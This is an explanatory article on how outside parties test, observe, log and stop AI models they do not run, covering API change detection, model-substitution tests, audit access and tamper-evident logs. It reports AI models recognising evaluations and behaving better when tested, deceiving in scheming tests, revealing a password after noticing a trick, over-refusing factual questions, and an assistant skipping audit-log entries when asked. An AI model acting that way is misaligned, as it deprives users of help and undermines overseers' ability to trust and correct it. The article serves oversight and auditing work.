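# How outside organisations can monitor or stop another company's deployed AI

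## What does monitoring another company's AI involve?

In outside monitoring, an organisation tests, observes or controls an AI model that it neither owns nor runs. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in words. Many now also work as agents, which pursue a goal by using other software to search, fill in forms, write code and spend money. A few companies train the strongest models, and far more build those models into their own products. A firm that relies on a model, or is harmed by one, therefore often cannot see directly what the model is doing. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in that position in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems.

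*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system that is in at least partial working use, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One complaint it records is that the companies that develop, host and provide AI each have only part of the information needed for monitoring.

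### The bank, the shop and the wrong order

Information about what an AI does can be scattered across several companies. In an imaginary example, a bank has put an assistant in its app, and a customer asks it to cancel her order for a coat she bought yesterday. The bank's software adds its own instructions and some of her account details to the message. It sends everything to a cloud company whose computers run the model, using an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model and receives its replies. The model first produces hidden reasoning, which is working text that the customer never sees. It then produces a tool call, a structured request for the bank's software to do something, in this case to open the shop's website and cancel the order. The software does this and returns the result to the model, which writes a reply to the customer.

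If the model puts the wrong order number into the tool call, the shop cancels a stranger's order, but the customer reads that all is well.

The developer is the company that trained the model and controls its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The bank is the deployer, the cloud company is the host and the customer is the user. The shop, the host and the card network that would carry a refund are all intermediaries, firms through which a model's traffic, tool use or payments pass. The stranger is an affected outsider. He has never dealt with the bank and is not told that an AI cancelled his order.

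Each step leaves a record with somebody. The table lists these records for the case where the bank uses the model through a service such as Amazon Bedrock, on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from many developers. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and companies charge for model use by the token.

| Record | Customer | Bank | Host | Developer | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
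| Prompts and replies | Her own chat | All, if it keeps a log | Up to 30 days for some models, no copy for others | None | None |
| Hidden reasoning | None | At most a summary or an encrypted copy, and a token count | Its computers produce the text; whether it keeps a copy is unclear | None | None |
| Tool calls | What the app displays | Requests and results, if it logs them | The text of the calls, where it stores outputs | None | The visits that result |
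| Account identity | Her own | Her name and account | The bank's account | At most what the host passes on | Names on its orders; in some schemes, a signed agent identity |
| Billing counts | None | Tokens bought | Tokens sold | At most what the host passes on | None |
| Server logs | None | Its own servers | Its own servers | None for this traffic | Its own website |

The stranger has no column because every cell in it would be empty. He has a cancellation email.

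The developer can see less than one might expect. AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For three recent Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), AWS normally keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them. Anthropic makes this review a condition of access but does not receive the content, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, so the bank's own log, which may be well or badly designed, may be the only full copy of the conversation.

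These arrangements can also change without the customer doing anything. In June 2026, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only under a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The setting still exists, but AWS now labels it "legacy" and no longer shares data with Anthropic under it, even for customers who chose it in June.

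If the bank had bought its model directly from a developer, the developer would also hold records of its use. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may include prompts, replies and the results of automatic classifiers, though approved customers can have their content left out. OpenAI treats account, usage and billing data as a separate category, so it still has a record of who used the API and how much when content is left out. When a model passes data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to the copy it receives.

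Deployers pay for a model's hidden reasoning but cannot read it. OpenAI reports how many tokens the reasoning took and bills for them, but does not return the reasoning through its API. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field with an encrypted copy of the reasoning attached. *Thinking*, an Anthropic guide for programmers, states that no setting returns the raw text. If the order number went wrong somewhere in the reasoning, the bank cannot read the raw text to find the error.

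Organisations further from the bank know less about who the customer is. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a hash of the username, a scrambled code that stays the same for one person without naming them. The card networks Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, to build schemes for agents that shop. Under the procedure Visa sets out for merchants, the agent signs its request cryptographically and the shop's server checks the signature against the agent's public key. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that a shop in such a scheme can recognise a registered agent, tell whether it has come to browse or to pay, and link it to a consumer. The shop would not learn what the customer had asked for. Outside such schemes, it may have little more than a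 line in its server log.

### Testing, observing and stopping

Testers send a model their own inputs and study its replies. Anyone who can buy access can do this. A researcher could send ten thousand cancellation requests to the developer's model and count the wrong order numbers. She would learn a lot about the model but less about the bank's assistant, which also has the bank's instructions, filters and connection to customer accounts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported and the British defence institute RUSI published, draws the same distinction between a model, the trained artefact, and a system, an application built with the model. One model can be used in many systems with quite different risks.

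Observing means seeing what the model does in real use, either from records or from a point the traffic passes through. Only observation would reveal the stranger's order. A single conversation may not be enough, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for storing requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Accidents can also be hard to recognise from one case. The same wrong cancellation at forty banks suggests a fault in the model, but each bank sees only its own case, which looks like a slip.

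Stopping a model requires control over something it depends on. The bank can switch its assistant off, and the shop can refuse the visit. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend a customer that breaks its terms or doesn't answer its questions. OpenAI's *Safety checks* advertises that, where deployers send safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one end user instead of the whole organisation.

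The party that can stop a model is often not the one that knows what the model did. A shop can block every AI agent without reading any of their conversations. A researcher with excellent evidence of a fault can publish it but may have no way to stop the model. Stopping a model does not always require a stored record either. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic applies its real-time safety classifiers even to traffic from customers it has exempted from storage.

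### How far inside, and when

Most writing on outside scrutiny classifies it by how much access the outsider has to the model. With black-box access, the outsider can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and its internal activity, meaning the values it computes while processing a particular input. Hurel and colleagues also include full training data and development documents in white-box access, and they add a grey-box level between the two. With grey-box access, an evaluator might see the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, or retrain the model slightly on data they choose.

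How much access an outsider needs depends on the question. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Some of those who advised it thought much more access would be needed to judge how much damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model. Black-box testers, who see only inputs and outputs, may also misread why a certain input goes with a certain output, because they don't know the model's design.

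Deeper access to the model would not have helped in the coat example, however. An evaluator with all the weights on her own computer could spend a year studying how the model handles order numbers and never learn that it cancelled a stranger's order on a particular afternoon, because that fact is in the bank's and the shop's logs. Hurel and colleagues list seven types of access that evaluators may need, from model outputs to computing hardware. They leave out records of real use, which is reasonable in a work on model evaluation. But this means that "white-box" access, which sounds like full access, covers the model and not the records of what it has done.

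An evaluator can test a model before or after release, but can observe real use only after release. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release are not enough. Developers run them mostly in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. A model may also give different answers to the same input. And some models have recognised that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

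Findings also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model, the software around it changes and users find new uses for it. It recommends combining occasional deep assessments of slow-changing matters such as governance, fresh reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated checks on whatever changes fastest, such as API behaviour.

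### Who wants to look

The bank is an outside monitor, since it neither owns nor runs the model. It wants to know whether the assistant makes costly mistakes and whether the developer has changed something. Specialist evaluators check whether a developer's claims about safety and capability are accurate. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products anyone can use.

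A regulator asks the narrower question of whether someone broke a rule, and a bank's supervisor is more likely to be checking the bank than the AI's developer. Academic researchers look for patterns across many people, such as worse answers for one group of loan applicants, and want to publish what they find. A rival developer wants to know how the model works and how to match it. To the developer being monitored, a rival's queries can look much like a researcher's, which is one reason developers are wary of both. Hurel and colleagues list theft of the model and reconstruction of its capabilities among the risks of giving evaluators access.

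Intermediaries mostly care about what happens on their own services. An online shop, for example, wants to know whether a visitor is a program, who it is acting for and whether its payment could be reversed.

Victims ask what happened, whose model did it and who will put it right. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The stranger would have to trace the harm from the shop to the bank and then to the bank's host, and he has no contract with the bank or its host.

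### Four measures

Monitors this different can be compared on four measures. Coverage is the share of a model's real activity that reaches the monitor. The shop sees every visit an agent makes to its own site but none of the agent's other activity. Depth is how much the monitor learns about each event, which can range from a token count to the text of a conversation to the model's internal activity. An evaluator with white-box access before release has great depth but no coverage of real use.

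Speed is how soon after an event the monitor learns of it. It matters partly because records expire. If the stranger discovers the loss of his order after five weeks, a host that deletes its copies after 30 days will normally have nothing left to show him. Power to act is what the monitor can do with what it learns, such as publishing a complaint, withholding payment or, at most, cutting off the model.

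A monitor can score well on one of these four and badly on the others, and in the coat example nobody scores well on all of them. The bank has the conversation that would explain the mistake and the shop has the order that needs restoring, but neither has any reason to look until the stranger complains.

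## What can an outsider learn through a model's API?

In the coat example, the bank, its supervisor, a university group and a rival developer could all test the model through an API in much the same way. Suppose the bank wants to know if the model behind its assistant changes. Its engineers write 200 cancellation requests and record the correct order number for each. They reuse the same requests every time, because otherwise they could not tell a change in the model from a change in the test. They also fix the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Every night, a program sends each request ten times and stores the replies.

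The repeats are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One wrong order number on Tuesday is weak evidence of a change if the model has always got that request wrong now and then. The engineers therefore compare how often each kind of answer came up. If 20 of Monday's 2,000 replies had a wrong number and 80 of Tuesday's did, they can calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. When the p-value falls below a threshold that they set in advance, they report a change and ask the host what happened. They need to choose the threshold carefully, because at the usual 5%, a bank that tests every night would get about 18 false alarms a year.

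Query testing doesn't reveal what the model does for other people, because the API sends each customer only the replies to their own requests. A tester who finds a problem can only complain, publish the finding or switch to another provider. But query testing is cheap and needs nobody's help.

### Has the model changed?

Testing on a schedule used to cost too much for most outsiders. DailyBench, a project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks one model every hour for $0.14 a year. Each check sends the letter "x" and asks for one token back. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These log probabilities vary even when the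 model hasn't changed, because hosts process requests in batches and on different chips, so the method compares averages over 24 readings with averages over the next 24. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters nearly all its weights, so it tends to change the log probabilities even for an unrelated one-letter prompt.

The team watched 189 endpoints, the addresses at which a provider serves a particular model, for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and which buyers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. An outsider using this method can learn when a change happened but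 not what caused it, since new chips can shift the measurements as well as a new model can.

Providers can also withhold the data. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models, but its own API still accepted them.

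*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect changes in a model without log probabilities, using prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. A model turns its score z for each token into a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one of two tied scores rises by 0.1, the split at a temperature of 1 moves from 50–50 to about 52–48, which is too small a change to notice in a few samples. At a temperature of 0.01, the same rise gives the leading token more than 99.99% of the answers. Fifteen short requests are enough for a check. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matches a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model.

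The method failed on two models on Amazon Bedrock, because the API hides their reasoning and a tester cannot see the first token. Someone should still be checking deployed models, because serious faults can last for weeks before anyone detects them. Chauvin and colleagues report that this happened at Anthropic in 2025, when infrastructure faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point.

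### Is it the model the seller names?

A buyer may also doubt that the provider ever served the advertised model. A provider can save money by secretly serving a smaller model or a quantised version, whose weights are stored at lower precision. To check this, a tester needs a trusted copy of the advertised model to compare with.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the provider and a trusted copy the same 25 fragments of Wikipedia to continue, and collected about ten continuations of each from both. Their test counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token. If both sides run the same model, a pair with one continuation from each side should agree as often as a pair from one side. The distance between the two is

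MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are continuations from the trusted copy, q and q′ come from the provider, k measures how far two continuations match and E is the average over pairs. To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the researchers calculated it again and again for two batches that both came from the trusted copy.

In trials on quantised and watermarked models the test had a median power of 77.4%, which means that it caught an alteration about three times in four. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had published, and no single audit cost more than a dollar. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was. A mismatch is not proof of fraud, because quantisation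 or a programming error could cause it, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The company did not see the results before publication.)

A dishonest provider can defeat this test fairly easily. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed a full model's answers with those of its quantised version. When one answer in five came from the quantised version, the test flagged a substitution no more often than it would by chance. Classifiers they trained to tell the two versions apart by their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name worked no better, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one.

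Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments more promising. These are sealed areas of a processor that can certify which code and weights they are running. In their trial, using one reduced total output by under 3% when the machine was busy. But the provider has to install it, and has little reason to do so if it is hiding something.

The worst results so far come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Fifteen are run by individuals who do not properly identify themselves. The team tested 24 endpoints at three popular services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Some published findings about named models may therefore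 describe other models.

For a few cents, an outsider can now check whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that relies on models' tendency to favour certain answers when they make arbitrary choices, such as picking a "random" number. The test puts five such questions to the reseller 50 times each and compares the tallies with a stored record of 5,000 answers from a trusted source. Each question gets a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the possible answers. A formula then combines the five p-values so that one very small value can determine the result. For the four models whose costs were calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

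An honest reseller can also fail the test if it uses a different hidden instruction or setting. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by recording which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, on the theory that extra instructions change a model's wording more than its choice of tool. Tool choice is also closer to the behaviour that matters to a bank whose assistant mainly calls tools.

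With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the trusted source is the developer's own API. These tests can therefore expose a dishonest reseller, but they cannot detect a model swap by the developer, because the reference would change too. The bank would have to compare this month's answers with last month's instead.

### What would more access add?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much these outside testers would gain from deeper access to a model, and whether more queries or more computing could make up for lacking it. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing job, and varied its access, data and compute. The lowest level of access is the model's output. The next adds the raw scores behind the output, and further levels add the hidden layers, the stages of calculation inside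 the model, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input. Data is the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges when the job is detecting lies. Compute is the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Researchers trained probes for every combination of resources, 64 times each with different random choices, and scored them on cases not used in training. On a plot of the results, contour lines connect combinations with equal scores. Where a contour slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the score.

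| Job | Models under audit | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Spot manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Spot lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 exchanges per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

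The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the hidden layers cut it by at most 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them. A supervisor who suspects that a bank's loan model treats two groups differently could learn a good deal through queries alone.

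In the second job, a dishonest developer receives one query but reports the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, nearest the input, added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

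For the third job, the researchers used a public collection of true and false replies from four large language models, some of which had been told to deceive. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Probes given 100 exchanges and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 exchanges and no hidden layers. With 3,000 exchanges and one layer, they scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. The value of access also depended on the model, since probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral.

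These scores fell sharply when the kind of lie changed. Probes with full access and all the data averaged 0.99 on the lies they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. When a model lied by deliberately choosing a wrong answer to a harmful question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often lowered the scores on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes had learned to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself.

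The exact exchange rates are unlikely to hold elsewhere. The classifiers in the first two jobs take only five numbers as input, which makes them tiny beside any commercial model, and they were trained on artificial data. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test cases, which makes the probes look better than they usually are, though a cleverer method might get more out of the same access. The contrast between the jobs is more believable because it has a simple explanation. An outsider with an API account can measure a pattern in a model's answers, but if the company sends her false ones, more questions of the same kind may not help.

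### When someone recognises the test

If a provider can tell tests from ordinary requests, it can answer the tests with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues describe. Public benchmark questions are easy to recognise, and so is a test that sends the letter "x" every hour. Miao and colleagues, whose test repeats five questions 50 times, accept that a reseller could evade it this way. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for open-weight models that is meant to resist such rerouting by avoiding specially constructed queries. Testers can also keep their questions secret, vary them and spread them over time and accounts, but each precaution makes it harder to compare new results fairly with earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues think that this kind of cheating would risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere,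 and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. It is reasonable to rely on those risks to deter a large cloud company, but not an anonymous reseller.

Some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave better as a result, so a test can mislead even if the company does nothing to distort it. Test prompts are often easy to recognise because they contain an invented customer, an obvious temptation and little else. A tester who sees only the answers could not tell whether the model behaved well because it had detected the test. The bank can run more realistic tests than a university can, because it can build them from real customer conversations and use its own assistant. It still could not be sure that the model had not detected them.

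### When rivals test each other

Black-box testing can go further when the developer cooperates. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reports in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, as any customer would. But both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters that would otherwise have interrupted the tests.

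OpenAI found Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 very good at keeping to their original instructions. Both got a perfect score on a test in which users try to extract a password. On a harder version, Opus 4 at least once noted in its reasoning that someone was trying to trick it, then printed the password in its reply. The Claude models did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that aim to get past a model's training. When asked for facts they might get wrong, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas the OpenAI models answered more often and made more mistakes. In tests for scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

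According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models harder to jailbreak than ordinary chat models.

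Neither company presented the results as a ranking. OpenAI had collected some of its trick conversations by attacking its own models and then replayed them word for word to Claude, which may have different weak points. Some apparent failures were errors by the automatic grader. The tests also put models in deliberately difficult situations, so the rates do not estimate how often customers encounter such behaviour. Still, each company published specific criticism of the other's products and had good reason to look hard for faults. The exercise required only an API, tests that the other company had not designed, and permission.

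### Testing without an invitation

Most testers do not have permission to test a model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that a company's usage policy generally forbids attempts to draw out a range of undesirable outputs, including many that are legal, and that breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help a fraudster has to ask it to, which the policy forbids. Shayne Longpre, who led the proposal, said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers at several companies had lost their accounts and that some were also afraid of hurting their chances of a job there.

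American anti-hacking law is a smaller risk to outside testers than it once was. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the Act when he looked up a number plate for money in a database he was entitled to use, because he had misused his access rather than entered an area closed to him. By that reasoning, a paying customer who asks a model forbidden questions has probably not committed a crime under the Act. But the Court did not decide whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can close off an area. A tester who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue,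 and a test for bias or bad advice may not count as security research.

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused it on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. The refusal did not settle whether using a jailbreak prompt counts as bypassing a technical measure, so a careful university lawyer may still advise researchers against using one.

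If the companies' own rules are the main obstacle, the companies can change them. The 2024 proposal asks them to voluntarily promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from being sued, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. Companies have some reason to hesitate, because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Goyal and colleagues also point out that people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's version of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* says the promises would cover only people who obey the law and follow strict rules for disclosing flaws, and that someone would judge this afterwards. That would exclude people who falsely claim to be researchers, but honest testers could not be sure they were protected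 while testing.

Companies have offered something narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given free API use to researchers they approve, and have paid outsiders to find flaws under rules the companies set. Longpre objects that companies explicitly permit safety research only through selective schemes like these. Except where the law gives vetted researchers a right of access, the developer decides who may test its models and can withdraw the account of anyone who tests them without permission.

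## What would a mandatory logging hook record, and who could read it?

A tester with an API account can see how a model answers her own requests, but not the request that led it to cancel a stranger's order. To see that request, she needs a log, a stored record of what the model received, produced and did. Most companies that run AI agents keep logs for their own engineers. A logging hook is a point in a system where it must write a record that someone else can obtain. If the law made hooks mandatory, their value would depend largely on who writes the record and whether anyone can check it.

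### A record of the wrong order

Suppose that the customer's coat is order 58241 and the model asks the shop to cancel order 58214. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why a reader would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 14:02:07 | To find the same event in the shop's log |
| Model version | Exact version of the model and of the bank's instructions | To see whether the fault began with a change |
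| Agent identifier | The bank's assistant, session 88213 | To separate this agent from the bank's others |
| Account identifier | A scrambled code for the customer | To find her other conversations without naming her |
| Input | "Cancel the coat I bought yesterday", with her order details (58241) | To know what the model had to work with |
| Output | "Your order has been cancelled" | To know what the customer was told |
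| Tool call | Cancel order 58214; the shop's reply: done | To know what the agent did |
| Approval | None requested | To know whether a person could have stopped it |
| Safety flag | None | To find cases that a classifier thought suspicious |

Anyone who compared the input with the tool call would see that two digits had changed places. The safety flag would not lead them to this record, because safety classifiers mostly look for misuse and this was an ordinary mistake. The bank would need a separate check, such as a program that compares the order numbers.

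Engineers tend to neglect the approval field. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that current logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that this is too little for high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns between people and the AI, such as unclear roles or poor oversight. If a bank employee had approved the cancellation, an investigator would want to know what was on her screen, because she could hardly have caught the error if she saw only "cancel order 58214?"

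An agent may also start other agents to do parts of its work. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that no methods exist for determining when an agent has done this. Each agent's record should therefore include the identifier of any agent that started it, though this only works if the software passes the identifier on.

### Where to put the hook

If the server that runs the model writes the record, one hook covers every customer of that server. The record can also include the hidden reasoning, which deployers never receive in full. The server belongs to the developer if the bank buys directly from the developer, and to the host if the bank buys through a cloud. Either way, the server receives only what the bank sends. Its record would include the model's request to cancel order 58214, but it would show whether the cancellation went through only if the bank's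 software reported that, and it might never show whether an employee approved the cancellation.

The bank's own application can record more, because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a deployer generally has access to everything an agent produces. The bank also knows who its customer is. But forty banks might keep forty different kinds of log, and each bank would be recording evidence of its own mistakes.

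A gateway, which relays requests to the model and returns the replies, could write records in one format for many deployers. An independent firm running it would have less reason to leave anything out. The gateway would capture tool calls, and usually their results, because the bank's software has to send those back to the model. It would miss the raw reasoning and any approval given inside the bank. It would also miss traffic the bank sent by another route, so the host would have to refuse requests that did not come through the gateway. A firm that collected so many companies' conversations would also be an attractive target for thieves.

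### On request, in batches or live

Sharing records only on request takes few resources and exposes few conversations, but it works only if someone knows there is something to ask for and the bank still has the record when they ask. If each bank sent its supervisor a weekly batch, the supervisor could notice the same wrong cancellation at forty banks, though up to a week late. Of these arrangements, only a live feed would let an outsider step in while an agent was still making the mistake.

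Somebody would have to read the feed, though. If the bank's assistant handled 50,000 conversations a day and a filter picked out 1% of them, reviewers would have 500 to read a day from one bank. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) doubts that conventional monitoring will work on agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. In practice, another program would do most of the reading, and people would see what it selected.

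The bank could also combine these methods by handing over conversations only on request while sending an outsider a steady stream of short codes. The codes would reveal nothing about the conversations but would make the log hard to alter afterwards.

### Has anyone changed the log?

These codes come from a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. If the function is secure, nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each event also depends on the code before it:

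h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the record of event i, h_i is its code, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0. The following example uses invented four-character codes, though real ones are much longer.

| Event | Code in the original log | Code if someone alters event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer asks to cancel order 58241 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Assistant cancels order 58214 | b09a | e35f |
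| 3. Assistant tells her the order is cancelled | 44d2 | 91b7 |

At 14:03 the bank sends the latest code, 44d2, to an outside auditor. The stranger complains a month later, and someone at the bank changes event 2 so that the assistant seems to have cancelled the right order. When the auditor asks for the log and recalculates the codes, the last one is 91b7 instead of the 44d2 in her files, so she knows the log has changed. Deleting event 2 would also change the final code, because event 3 would then follow 7c1e instead of b09a.

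The chain is of little use unless the bank sends codes to an outsider. A bank that kept all the codes itself could alter event 2, recalculate the codes from that point on and produce a log with no visible flaw. The bank also needs to send codes often. If it sends one code each midnight, an employee who notices the mistake at 14:05 has almost ten hours to rewrite the afternoon's entries.

Companies must also be able to delete personal data without making the whole log look forged. One solution is to hash each record together with a random number and chain the hashes instead of the records. The company can later delete a record and its random number but keep the hash, and an auditor can still verify the rest of the chain.

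### Events that nobody wrote down

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. If the bank's software had failed to record the tool call, the chain would contain only the customer's request and the assistant's reply, and every code would match. The codes would also match if the software had originally recorded the wrong order number.

Microsoft's Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a company's files, had this kind of omission. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that it could summarise a file without recording the access in the audit log if he asked it not to include a link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault that August. Hash-chaining the log would not have exposed it, because there was no entry to alter.

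An outsider needs a second record to find events missing from the log, and it must come from a company that had no part in writing the log. One option is the host's bill. Suppose the host charges the bank for 48.2 million tokens in a month, but the requests in the bank's log add up to 48.05 million. If a typical conversation uses 3,000 tokens, the missing 150,000 would amount to about 50 conversations. The log has to include the count of hidden reasoning tokens, because the host charges for those too. A monthly total is too coarse to reveal one missing conversation, because failed requests and retries could explain such a small gap. A list of request numbers from the host would be better, since the auditor could check each one against the log.

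If the bank had logged the conversation and its token count but left out the tool call, the auditor could detect the omission from the shop's records but not from the bill. If the shop counted 312 cancellations by the bank's assistant and the bank's log contained 311, the auditor would know that one was missing and could ask the shop which. This check covers only the agent's dealings with that shop. It also requires the two companies to be independent of each other, so it is weaker when one company runs the model, the agent and the tools.

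### Whose agent was it?

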